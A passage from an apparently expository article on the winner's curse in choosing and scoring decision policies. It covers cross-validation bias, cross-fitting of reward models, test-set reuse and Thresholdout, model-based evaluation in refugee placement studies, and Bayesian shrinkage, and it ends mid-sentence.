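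Cross-validation reduces the noise by using every sample for scoring. The analyst divides the samples into $K$ equal parts, called folds, chooses a policy using all but one fold, scores it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been used once for scoring. The average of the $K$ scores estimates the average expected reward of $K$ policies, each trained on a fraction $(K-1)/K$ of the data, and the analyst usually deploys none of them.

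### When losing one sample ruins the policy

In the example with 100 items and three samples of each, the policy includes every item with a positive sample mean. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets aside one sample of every item, includes the items whose other two samples average above zero, and scores that policy on the samples set aside. It does this three times, setting aside a different sample of each item each time, and averages the scores.

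Gupta and colleagues found that this procedure gives an average total of −1.86. The policy based on all three samples is worth 2.97. Anyone who trusted the cross-validated figure would include no items, which earns zero rather than a loss.

The figure is nearly exact as an estimate of what a policy based on two samples is worth, which is −1.87. Such a policy includes 11.8 of the 14 good items on average, down from 12.5 with three samples, and 13.6 of the 86 bad ones, up from 9.5. Losing a sample makes every decision a little less reliable, and since there are about six bad items for each good one, most of the new mistakes are bad items included by chance.

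The normal formulas give the same comparison for larger samples.

| Samples per item | Measured total | Leave-one-out total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.4 | −1.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 11.7 |

Each leave-one-out total equals the true total for a policy chosen with one fewer sample, so cross-validation's error depends on how quickly the policy is still improving as samples are added. With eight samples per item, the leave-one-out total is only 7% too low. The clinic's policy improves slowly, while the 100-item policy improves quickly.

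Leave-one-out also withholds less data from the policy than any other form of splitting. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a single held-out test set and five-fold, ten-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation can all perform poorly for choosing policies when a problem has many unknown quantities and few samples of each. Some corrections avoid withholding data by estimating the gap from the full data set.

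### Cross-validation as an estimate of the best achievable reward

People often use a cross-validated score to estimate what the best option would earn, and Van Hasselt proves that this estimate is never too high on average. Let $w_a$ be the probability of choosing action $a$ from the selection folds, and let $\mu_a$ be that action's true mean. The scoring fold is independent of the choice, so the expected score is $\sum_a w_a\mu_a$. This weighted average cannot exceed the largest true mean, and it is lower whenever an inferior action has some chance of being chosen. The shortfall is the expected regret of choosing with the smaller samples.

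If all the actions are equally good, cross-validation is an unbiased estimate of the best true mean, while the highest measured reward has its largest bias. When one action is better, cross-validation can be the more biased of the two. With two actions, the highest measured reward overestimates the best true mean by the optimism, and a score on fresh samples underestimates it by the regret. By the two-action formulas, the regret exceeds the optimism once the true lead $D$ is more than about 0.61 times $t$, the standard deviation of the measured lead. For recovery rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and 100 patients per treatment, the higher measured rate overestimates the best rate by 0.2 percentage points on average, and the chosen treatment's score on fresh patients underestimates it by 0.8 points.

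Van Hasselt found the same reversal in two experiments:

- A website shows 30 advertisements to 300,000 visitors, and the true click rates are evenly spaced from 2% to 5%. Even leave-one-out cross-validation had a larger bias than the highest measured click rate.
- An analyst fits polynomials of different degrees to 81 noisy points and looks for the degree with the lowest prediction error. The best degree has an expected squared error of 4.34. Over 1,000 data sets, picking the best score made the error look too small by 0.018 on average. Adding an outer round of leave-one-out cross-validation made it look too large by 0.190.

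With 3,000 advertisements and the same total number of visitors, using the highest measured click rate changed from the most accurate method to the least accurate. Each advertisement then had only 100 visitors, so the true differences between advertisements were small compared with the noise in the measured click rates.

The best way to split the data also depended on the problem. Van Hasselt tested a reversed form of cross-validation that uses one fold to choose and all the others to score, which makes worse choices but gives steadier scores. Its leave-one-out version had a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points with both 30 and 3,000 advertisements. That was by far the largest error of any method with 30 advertisements, but nearly the smallest with 3,000.

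Van Hasselt cites a 1968 proof that, for two normally distributed options, no estimate of the larger true mean is unbiased for all values of the two means. The larger mean has a kink where the two means are equal, but the average of any reasonable estimate changes smoothly there, so the average can't equal the larger mean everywhere. Van Hasselt suggests calculating both the highest score and a cross-validated one, since the true value often lies between them and close agreement is a good sign.

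This downward bias matters when the goal is to estimate how good the best policy could be. Someone deploying the chosen policy needs to know that policy's own expected reward, and for them the relevant drawback of splitting is that it leaves fewer samples for training.

### Splitting the reward model but not the policy

With logged data, an analyst often uses the same samples to fit a reward model and choose a policy before scoring that policy. Cross-fitting predicts each record's reward with a model fitted on the other folds, so no record is used to fit the model that predicts its own reward. But if the analyst used all the records to choose the policy, each record is still used to score a policy that it influenced.

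Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested whether cross-fitting the reward model is enough to remove the gap. The policies in this benchmark rank people by their estimated benefit from a treatment and treat the highest-ranked until the budget runs out, such as by sending a retention offer to the 20% of customers most likely to respond. Li chose each policy on the same records that scored it and compared three doubly robust estimates. The first used the same records throughout, the second cross-fitted only the reward model, and the third also relearned the policy for each fold.

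The table gives their average errors, in units of reward, on two data sets. The errors are measured against the true reward of the policy chosen on all the records. One data set is fully synthetic, and the other, IHDP, combines real records from an infant-health programme with simulated outcomes.

| Data | No splitting | Only the reward model split | Policy split as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | +0.18 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
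| IHDP | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.02 |

Cross-fitting the reward model alone made the optimism worse. It did so in all eight settings with known true effects, by 16% to 36%.

A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the earlier policy chose treatments by tossing a coin, so a matching record has weight 2, and suppose luck raised one patient's reward by $e$. A doubly robust estimate adds the model's prediction to the weighted error of that prediction. If the model has never seen this patient and predicts the expected reward correctly, the luck contributes $2e$ to the total. A model fitted to this record has absorbed some share $h$ of the luck. Its prediction is too high by $he$ and its remaining error is $(1-h)e$, so the luck contributes

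$$he+2(1-h)e=(2-h)e .$$

Good and bad luck cancel out for a policy fixed in advance, with or without cross-fitting. But a policy chosen on these records tends to follow the actions that had good luck. Overfitting the model had removed part of that luck from the score, and cross-fitting restores it in full.

Relearning the policy for each fold reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in the eight settings. For this result, Li compared each score with the true rewards of the policies actually tested, and calls the improvement "close to definitional". The table's last column makes a harder comparison, with the policy that an organisation would deploy. Those errors are still small, so training on fewer records made little difference in these two cases. Li warns that the split estimate is not an unbiased estimate of the full-data policy's reward, for the reason shown in the 100-item example.

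The evidence covers a narrow range of cases. Seven of the eight settings use the same IHDP records with different simulated outcomes. Li generated every log artificially, with known treatment probabilities of at least 0.02, and considered only a single treatment with equal costs. Three data sets from randomized trials showed no material optimism to remove. When Li used different kinds of model for the policy and the rewards, cross-fitting the reward model alone increased the optimism on four of five data sets and made almost no difference on the fifth. The direction also held on records of 11,400 pairs of twins, where the outcomes of both siblings stand in for the two actions. Li does not establish when the effect is large, and reports that it is negligible in a simple model with normal errors.

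### Confidence intervals for a learned treatment rule

A biased score also makes the confidence interval around it unreliable. In *Performance and Application of Estimators for the Value of an Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule*, Montoya, Skeem and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,000 randomized trials, each with 1,000 patients. Each patient had four measured characteristics and a good or bad outcome. Treating everyone and treating no one each gave a good outcome about 46% of the time, while the best possible treatment rule gave one 56% of the time.

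Montoya and colleagues learned a treatment rule in each trial by combining several prediction methods. They repeated the study with three sets of methods, from simple regressions to a set that included neural networks and random forests. They scored the rules with targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which fits a reward model and then adjusts its predictions to agree with the weighted observed rewards. The cross-validated version fits the model and the rule on the training folds, then adjusts the predictions and calculates the score on the remaining fold.

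These results are for the most flexible collection of methods. Bias is in percentage points, and coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value.

| Rule scored | Bias, no splitting | Coverage, no splitting | Bias, cross-validated | Coverage, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | −0.67 | 91.0% | −0.07 | 94.7% |
| Learned from the trial | 12.74 | 22.5% | 0.13 | 93.9% |

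When the rule was fixed in advance, an overfitted reward model caused only a small error, in the opposite direction. Almost all of the 12.74 points therefore comes from learning the rule on the same patients used to score it. That error is larger than the roughly ten points that the best possible rule gains over treating everyone. Splitting the data also reduced the standard deviation of the estimates from 10.9 points to 2.6.

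The cross-validated intervals are for the average reward of the rules learned in the folds. None of the methods gave reliable intervals for the reward of the best possible rule. The intervals' coverage of that reward ranged from 14% to 80%, largely because the learned rules were worse than the best one, which no scoring method can correct.

Montoya and colleagues also applied the cross-validated method to a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for 441 adults with mental illness who had been in the criminal justice system. The learned rule gave the therapy to people with low substance use. Under this rule, an estimated 61.4% of participants would avoid re-arrest (interval 54.8% to 67.9%). That was 0.35 percentage points lower than if everyone received the therapy and 0.18 points lower than if no one did. The intervals for both differences extended more than six points below zero and more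 than five points above it. The trial therefore found no evidence that personalising the treatment helps, though it could have missed a benefit of several points.

### Using the held-out samples more than once

If an analyst scores ten policies on the held-out samples and keeps the one with the highest score, those samples are no longer independent of the choice. The gap returns, as it would when choosing among ten actions in a single situation. With ten equally good policies, independent errors and 500 held-out coin-toss rewards, the gap is 3.4 percentage points.

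If the analyst drew up the list of policies before looking at any held-out scores, the union bound still applies, and the deduction is small even for a long list. With 1,000 policies and 50,000 held-out samples, it is only one percentage point at 95% confidence. The overestimate can be larger when earlier scores influence which policies the analyst tries next. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes an extreme case, the boosting attack of Blum and Hardt, in which the overestimate after $i$ tests on $N$ samples grows like $\sqrt{i/N}$. For $i$ policies fixed in advance, the best score is too high only by an amount of order $\sqrt{\ln i/N}$.

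The attack is simple when the task is to predict coin tosses:

- The analyst submits $i$ random prediction rules and sees how each one scores on the held-out samples.
- Any rule that scores below 50% gets its answers reversed, so every rule is now right slightly more than half the time on these samples, by about $0.4/\sqrt N$ on average.
- The final rule takes a majority vote of all the others, which adds up their small advantages. Its measured accuracy is about $\Phi(0.8\sqrt{i/N})$.

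With 10,000 held-out samples and 1,000 rules, the vote scores 60% on them, although its accuracy on new cases is 50%. The best single rule would have scored 51.6%.

An analyst can do much the same thing without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. As a precaution, the analyst keeps an attribute only if it correlates with the label in the same direction in both sets, and by at least one standard error in each. About 500 attributes pass by luck, with an average held-out correlation of only 0.015. A classifier that combines them scores over 63% on the held-out records, even though its true accuracy is 50%. Cross-validating the correlations would not have helped, because the analyst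 would still have used the same records to choose the attributes and score the classifier.

### A held-out set that gives away little

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out samples. The analyst can see all the training samples and submits questions to the algorithm, such as "how accurate is this classifier?"

- Thresholdout calculates the answer on both the training samples and the held-out samples.
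- If the two differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training answer.
- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst therefore learns very little about the held-out samples except when a result from the training samples fails to hold up on them. The proof relies on differential privacy, which was developed to protect personal data. A differentially private algorithm gives nearly the same distribution of outputs if any single record changes, so an analyst who sees only its outputs cannot fit a policy closely to the records.

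Suppose the analyst asks $m$ questions and the budget is $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the truth until the analyst has overfitted the training samples $B$ times, provided that the number of held-out samples is of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\!\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\tfrac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\tau}\big)}\Big\}.$$

The first factor is the number of held-out samples needed to answer $m$ questions that the analyst fixed in advance. The second is how much that number must be multiplied when the answers influence later questions, and it depends mainly on how often the analyst overfits. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the number of held-out samples.

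But the theorem's constants are large. To guarantee that 10,000 answers stay within 0.05 of the truth at 95% confidence, it requires about 8 million held-out samples, even with a budget of one. In the experiment, Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 held-out samples and much less noise than the proof requires. Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting, and when 20 of the attributes carried real information, the analyst found a good classifier.

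### What repeated use has done in practice

The ordinary held-out set remains the standard in machine learning, and reusing it has done much less damage than the worst case. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants could test their models repeatedly against a public set. Fresh samples from the organisers showed little sign of overfitting to that set. Other researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks. Models scored 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet set, but kept nearly the same ranking. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) review this work in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* and attribute most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

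One explanation is that models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so a hundred of them offer far fewer chances for a lucky score than a hundred independent guesses would. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that overfitting a test set is harder when each question has many possible answers. Researchers are also trying to build better models, and few of them would exploit noise the way the boosting attack does.

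Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, in batches of 30 with randomly chosen settings. From each batch they picked one model by its score on a validation set and one by its score on the test set, then compared the two models' test scores. If the models picked in these two ways are equally good on average, the average difference in test score equals the gap.

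The two sets picked the same model in about 40% of batches on one image benchmark and nearly half on another, but in only about 12% on a benchmark of paraphrases. For 20 of the 24 combinations of model type and benchmark in the main results, the average difference in score was smaller than the score's standard deviation across runs. Rankings hardly changed when all the models were tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set, provided they report it.

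That conclusion suits comparisons in which every model gets the same treatment, because similar overestimates mostly cancel, but not forecasts of how a model will do on new cases. Averaging over many runs reduces run-to-run noise but does not remove the gap, which always has the same sign. Fregonara and colleagues also acknowledge that a model tuned on the test set has an unfair advantage over one tuned on a validation set. Because they drew the settings at random, their experiment measures the overestimate from picking the best of 30, but not the further overestimate from letting each result guide the next attempt.

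For a series of benchmark competitions, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets. After each round, the organisers turn the old test set into a validation set, which competitors can use to choose models, and score the next round on unused samples.

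## Why can the gap remain when the samples are fresh?

A held-out score is unbiased because it averages rewards that people in the held-out samples actually received. Model-based evaluation uses only the situations from those samples and replaces the rewards with a model's predictions. If the model overestimates the rewards of certain actions in certain situations, and the policy favours those actions there, the score is too high even when the samples are fresh.

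Write $\mu(x,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ in situation $x$, $\hat\mu(x,a)$ for the model's prediction, and $R(x,a)=\hat\mu(x,a)-\mu(x,a)$ for its error. The average score of a policy $\hat\pi$ is then

$$V(\hat\pi)+\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\hat\pi(x))\big].$$

Part of the model's error is noise from the samples used to fit it. An analyst can make this part harmless by choosing the policy with one model and scoring it with another, fitted to separate samples. The rest of the error is systematic and would recur if the analyst fitted the same kind of model to new samples. A second model shares this systematic error, so Bastani and colleagues argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that even the strictest splitting can fail. The strictest splitting uses four separate samples: one to fit the first model, one to choose the policy, one to fit the second model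 and one to supply the situations for scoring.

### Four common justifications

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fit a model to data, use it to optimize a decision, and report the improvement. A language model screened 875 abstracts and kept 111. After reading those papers in full, they found 55 that fitted the description, of which 53 used model-based evaluation. In 35 of the 53, the same fitted model both chose the policy and scored it. Many papers gave no justification for this. The others mostly relied on one or more of four:

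- The model is accurate on held-out data, changes little when refitted to resampled data, and is well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases it rates 30% likely to succeed do succeed.
- The actions in the historical data were random.
- The family of models is rich enough to contain the true relationship.
- One model chooses the policy, and another, fitted to separate samples, scores it.

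Accuracy was the most common defence, given in 25 papers, followed by stability in 19 and calibration in seven. Only four papers fitted a separate scoring model to held-out data. Nine reported confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the choice of policy. Bastani and colleagues did not measure the error in any of the 53 estimates.

The four justifications can look convincing together even when the predictions have large errors for the actions a new policy favors. The first three suggest that the predictions are nearly unbiased, and the fourth suggests that any remaining errors are unrelated to the policy. But a test of accuracy averages over the actions that people took in the past, so large errors on rare actions barely affect the result, and a new policy may concentrate on those actions.

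### A straight line fitted to a peak

The first of Bastani and colleagues' two constructions satisfies every justification except the third. In a version with specific numbers, a drug's dose can be anything from 0 to 1. The benefit rises linearly from 0 at no dose to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then falls linearly to 0 at a dose of 1. Past doses were uniformly random, and there are so many records that noise has no effect. The analyst fits the line $\hat\mu(t)=\beta t$, where $t$ is the dose.

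- Least squares gives $\beta=\mathbb{E}[t\,\mu(t)]/\mathbb{E}[t^2]=0.3317/0.3333=0.995$.
- The line rises all the way, so the policy with the highest predicted benefit is a dose of 1.
- The predicted benefit of that dose is 0.995, and its true benefit is 0. Random doses had an average benefit of 0.5.

The model passes the usual checks. It explains 96% of the variation in benefit, and any other large sample would give the same line. In a calibration check on the highest tenth of doses, the average prediction would be 0.945 and the average benefit 0.909, a difference few analysts would find alarming. The large errors occur only in the top 1% of doses, where the optimizer makes its choice.

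Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They needed it because the example has only one dimension. With many personal characteristics and many possible actions, far more combinations have little data, and a simple model can be badly wrong about them.

### Shrinkage toward the wrong value

A richer model does not necessarily solve this, because rich models need regularization, a penalty that pulls uncertain estimates toward zero or another default to keep the model from fitting noise. In the second construction, this penalty alone creates a false gain while all four justifications hold.

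Suppose an agency can send each refugee to location A or location B. Each refugee has one characteristic $x$, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is $bx$ plus noise at either location. Placement therefore makes no difference. Almost everyone in the records went to B. The analyst sets $t=1$ for B and $t=0$ for A, and fits

$$\hat\mu(x,t)=\beta_1t+\beta_2x+\beta_3tx .$$

The truth is in this family, with $\beta_2=b$ and the other two coefficients zero. The model goes wrong as follows:

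- At B the slope on $x$ is $\beta_2+\beta_3$. The many records from B show that this sum is $b$, but not how to divide it between the two coefficients.
- Ridge regression minimizes the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Putting all of $b$ on $\beta_2$ costs $\lambda b^2$, while splitting it evenly costs only $\lambda b^2/2$. With so few records from A to contradict it, the even split wins.
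- The model now predicts $bx$ at B but $bx/2$ at A. For anyone with a negative $x$, A looks better, so the policy sends those people to A and everyone else to B.
- The predicted average outcome is $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.20b$. The true average is zero under every policy.

People with poor prospects seem to do better at A only because the model has little information about A and predicts outcomes closer to average there. A second model, fitted to new records with the same penalty, would split $b$ the same way and produce the same false gain.

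Bastani and colleagues prove that the prediction error and the variation between samples can both shrink to zero while the false gain stays above about $0.13b$. In their theorem, the share of refugees sent to A falls as the number of records grows. If that share stayed fixed and the penalty fell to zero, the false gain would eventually disappear. They call the gain "arbitrarily large" because $b$ can be any size, but the gain is never more than about a fifth of the standard deviation in outcomes due to $x$.

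The size of the effect depends on the penalty. With $b=1$ and 1% of past refugees at A, the false gain is 0.18 when $\lambda=0.05$ and 0.03 when $\lambda=0.001$. At $\lambda=0.05$, the distorted predictions add only 0.003 to the mean squared error, while noise of standard deviation 1 adds 1, so the distortion would barely affect a test of accuracy.

The false gain also depends on what the penalty pulls the estimates toward. If the analyst sets $t=1$ for A instead of B, the same penalty of 0.05 pulls A's slope toward B's slope, and the false gain falls from 0.18 to 0.003. Regularization can create false differences between locations when it pulls each location's predictions toward a fixed value, and it tends to hide real ones when it pulls the locations toward one another.

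### Simulated refugees whom no policy could help

Bastani and colleagues chose refugee placement as their test case because governments and agencies already use algorithms for it. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) fitted a separate model of employment for each location, then assigned new arrivals to maximize predicted employment within each location's capacity. The algorithm raised predicted employment after 90 days in the United States from 34% to 48%, a relative gain of 41%, and predicted employment in the third year in Switzerland from 15% to 26%, a relative gain of 73%. The refugees in these tests, 919 in the United States and 888 in Switzerland, arrived after those used to fit the models, but their employment rates under the new assignments were predictions. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues wrote that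 the algorithm should ideally be tested in a randomized trial.

Ahani and colleagues also used a model-based evaluation and reported gains of roughly 20% to 40% for a tool called Annie MOORE. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (2021) reports that the American resettlement agency HIAS has used the tool since 2017. Bastani and colleagues say published gains range from 22% to 75%.

To see what the method would report when there was nothing to gain, they built an artificial version of the American data. They drew each refugee's age, sex, education, English, country of origin and other characteristics at random, in the proportions reported in 2018. They also assigned the refugees at random to 43 locations of realistic relative sizes. The probability that a refugee finds work is

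$$\tfrac12 f_X(\text{person})+\tfrac12 f_L(\text{location}).$$

Some people are more employable and some locations have more jobs, but nobody is especially suited to any one location. When every location is full, a refugee can move to a better one only if someone else leaves it. Expected employment is half the sum of the personal terms plus half the sum of the location terms, with each location's term counted once per slot. Neither sum depends on who goes where, so every full assignment has the same expected employment as a random one.

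Bastani and colleagues fitted models to 33,000 of these refugees, assigned 1,000 new ones, and repeated the assignment 250 times. Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in 2018, produced a false gain of around 60%. A penalized logistic regression and a random forest produced smaller false gains.

Bastani and colleagues then refitted the models to resampled versions of the training data, much as Ahani and colleagues had done to check their own results. Scoring with the refitted models reduced the false gain for the boosted trees but left it large. It removed most of the false gain for the random forest, although sizeable errors in both directions remained in other versions of the simulation. It removed none for the logistic regression, which they attribute to misspecification. A logistic regression adds up effects on a different scale from the one that generated the data, so every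 refitted model repeats much the same errors.

The simulation is a severe test because a gap is generally largest when all the choices are equally good. The 60% also came from a single model that both chose the assignment and scored it, so it includes the ordinary gap from noise as well as any systematic error. The resampled models do not separate the two because they reuse the original records. Bastani and colleagues did not simulate a scoring model fitted to entirely separate records, so their argument against that safeguard rests on the two constructions. They also stress that the simulation does not show that the real placement policies are ineffective.

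### Scoring with observed rewards

Inverse propensity weighting on held-out records avoids the problem because it uses no predictions. A doubly robust estimate uses predictions but corrects them with observed outcomes. In the example with locations A and B, when $b=1$, the policy sends refugees with $x=-1$ to A. The model predicts an outcome of −0.5 for them there, but the true average is −1. One in a hundred of these refugees went to A in the past, and their outcomes average 0.5 below the prediction. The estimate weights each of their errors by 100, so the average correction over the whole group is −0.5, which brings the estimate to −1. This correction works however bad the model is, provided the treatment probabilities are known.

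With many actions, the noise can be overwhelming. If 43 locations were equally large, a new assignment would send only about 23 of 1,000 refugees to the same location as the old one. At an employment rate of 34%, an estimate from those 23 would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 24,000 held-out refugees. The agency that supplied the American data in 2018 had records of 33,782 working-age refugees from six years, and only about 28% of them were free to go to any location.

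Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem. There are enough records to fit a model that passes the usual tests, but too few to check by weighting whether the gains it predicts are real. The analyst then has a precise estimate from the model that may be biased, and an unbiased estimate from weighting that is too imprecise to reveal the bias.

Weighting is sometimes impossible because the earlier policy never took some of the actions. It can also be impossible when actions can take any value, as with the drug dose, because the new policy's choice almost never exactly matches the recorded action. If nobody randomized the actions, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities and assume that the records include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Almost all the papers in the *Management Science* survey used observational data, and none used a randomized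 trial, so many could not have switched to weighting with known probabilities.

### The reply from real placements

Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both refugee-matching teams. One team, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with estimates based on observed outcomes. They returned to the American records, where they say that officers placed refugees without regard to their expected employment. They scored the original 2018 assignments and new ones made with Bayesian tree models. In some versions, they merged locations that each had less than 1% of placements into a single option to avoid very large weights.

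The table shows four of their ten comparisons. Gains are in percentage points over the actual employment rate of about 34%, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Assignment | Model-based gain | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 models | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 models, small locations merged | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
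| Newer models | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Newer models, small locations merged | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

The ten comparisons contain 30 estimates that use observed outcomes, including a second doubly robust version with narrower intervals. All 30 are positive, and 21 exceed the corresponding model-based figure. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results.

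The estimates show no sign of a large overstatement, but they are too imprecise to rule one out. For the 2018 assignments without merging, the narrower doubly robust interval runs from 1.1 to 20.6 points, so the model-based gain of 13.2 could be about right, too low, or as much as 12 points too high. Weighting alone is about as precise here as a simple average over 45 people. Six of the 30 intervals include losses. The estimates also reuse many of the same records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 30 separate studies would be.

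Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization may have made their predictions too conservative. Boosted trees limit how far any one pattern can move a prediction, which could lower the highest predictions. The newer Bayesian models also share information among small locations, which probably pulls their predictions toward the average. If the models found enough of the real differences between locations to make good matches but underestimated how large those differences were, the true gain would be larger than predicted. The opposite happens in the two-location example, where the penalty creates a difference that isn't there. Either is possible, and we can't tell which has occurred from a model's overall accuracy.

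### A randomized trial

The Swiss government has since tested a version of the algorithm directly. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family, from January 2020 to June 2023. A computer randomly decided whether each case received the algorithm's recommendation or a random one. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton, so the algorithm could not gain by sending more people to places with more jobs. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation each case had received.

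Over three years, refugees in the control group worked in 22.3% of months, and the algorithm raised that share by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33). In the 36th month, 44.8% of the adults in the control group had a job, and the algorithm raised that share by 4.6 points (0.8 to 8.5). The 2018 study had predicted a gain of 11 points at roughly the same stage.

The two policies differed, so the shortfall does not measure the winner's curse. The deployed algorithm had fewer facts about each refugee, had to place cases one at a time, and had to keep national groups in fixed proportions across the cantons. It is fairer to compare the observed gain with the model's predictions for the deployed policy. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the predicted gain in months worked was 3.0 points and the observed gain was 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7). So the predictions for those years were not noticeably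 too optimistic, though the interval is wide and the researchers had not planned this comparison by period in advance.

For cases placed in 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the observed effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bansak and colleagues think the pandemic changed which refugees found work where, so patterns learned from earlier records no longer held. Held-out records from before the pandemic came from a different labour market, so they would not have revealed this error, even with known probabilities and no reward model.

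## Can the gap be estimated and subtracted without holding samples out?

An analyst can use every sample to choose a policy, then estimate the gap and subtract it from the policy's score. Unlike holding samples out, this requires knowing things such as the size of the errors in the estimates. The subtraction corrects only for noise, so if a model systematically overestimates an action, as in the refugee constructions, the corrected score is still too high.

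### Shrinking the estimates before choosing

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates before comparing them. The analyst specifies a prior, a probability distribution for the true reward of options of this kind. Bayes' rule combines the prior with each option's measured reward to give a posterior mean, the average true reward given both. The analyst chooses the option with the highest posterior mean and reports that figure.

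Suppose the prior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and each measured reward $\hat\mu$ has an independent normal error with standard deviation $s$. The posterior density of the true reward $\mu$ is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(\hat\mu-\mu)^2}{2s^2}\Big).$$

This is another normal density, so its mean is at its peak, where $(\mu-m)/\tau^2=(\hat\mu-\mu)/s^2$. Solving for $\mu$ gives the posterior mean

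$$v=m+w(\hat\mu-m),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

Each estimate moves toward $m$, and noisy estimates move furthest.

Choosing the highest $v$ causes no disappointment on average if the prior is right. Given the data, the true reward of option $a$ averages $v_a$. The data also determine which option wins, so knowing the winner adds no information, and the winner's true reward averages the winner's $v$. The same argument works for any selection rule, including one that picks the second-best option. But the average is over true rewards drawn from the prior as well as over samples, so for one particular set of true rewards, the reported figure can be too high or too low.

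Suppose ten options have true rewards drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate has an error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 2.18, and the true reward of that option averages 1.09.

| Prior used | Average reported reward | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | +1.09 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (correct) | 1.09 | 0 |
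| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 1.74 | +0.65 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.65 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1.59 | +0.50 |

Shrinking equally noisy estimates toward the same value keeps their order, so the analyst picks the same option in every row. Shrinkage then corrects the score but does not change regret.

Shrinkage can improve the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. In an earlier example, picking the top 1% of items by raw estimate selected almost all worthless ones, because their estimates were ten times as noisy as those of the good items. With a normal prior that matches the mean and variance of all the true rewards, the noisy estimates shrink to within a few hundredths of the mean, 0.5, and nearly every selected item is good. The selected items have an average posterior mean of 1.08 and a true reward of 1.

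The shape of the prior also matters. The table uses the normal formulas to compare three ways of choosing which items to include in the example with 100 items and three samples of each.

| Prior used | Reported total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 3.0 |
| Normal, with the correct mean and variance | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Exact (14% worth 1, 86% worth −1) | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Using the normal prior more than doubles the true total, but its forecast is less than a third of what the policy earns. The prior has a mean of −0.72, so a reward of 1 is unusual under it, and it shrinks a sample mean of 1 to almost exactly zero. Under the exact prior, an item with that sample mean has an expected reward of 0.53.

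Analysts rarely know the prior, but with many options they can estimate it from the scores, an approach called empirical Bayes. The variance of the scores is about $\tau^2+s^2$, so subtracting the known error variance $s^2$ leaves an estimate of $\tau^2$. A fully hierarchical analysis also gives the prior's own parameters a distribution, and according to *The optimizer’s curse*, both Smith and Winkler's article and "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" used one. Companies can apply these methods to their past experiments, which show how large the effects of new features tend to be. *Overcoming the winner’s curse* (2024), from Amazon, considers firms that divide resources among product groups according to the measured effects of the features each group launched. Bayesian estimates remove the overstatement in this case if the prior is correct.

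### Allowing for the fact that an option won

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, developed a correction that works for any set of true rewards, so it needs no prior. Suppose the options have independent, normally distributed scores, and the runner-up scored $c$. If the winner had scored below $c$, it would not have won. Given that it won and what the others scored, its score therefore follows a normal distribution with everything below $c$ cut off, called a truncated normal distribution. If the winner's true reward is $\mu$ and its score has standard deviation $s$, the probability that it scores above $x$ is

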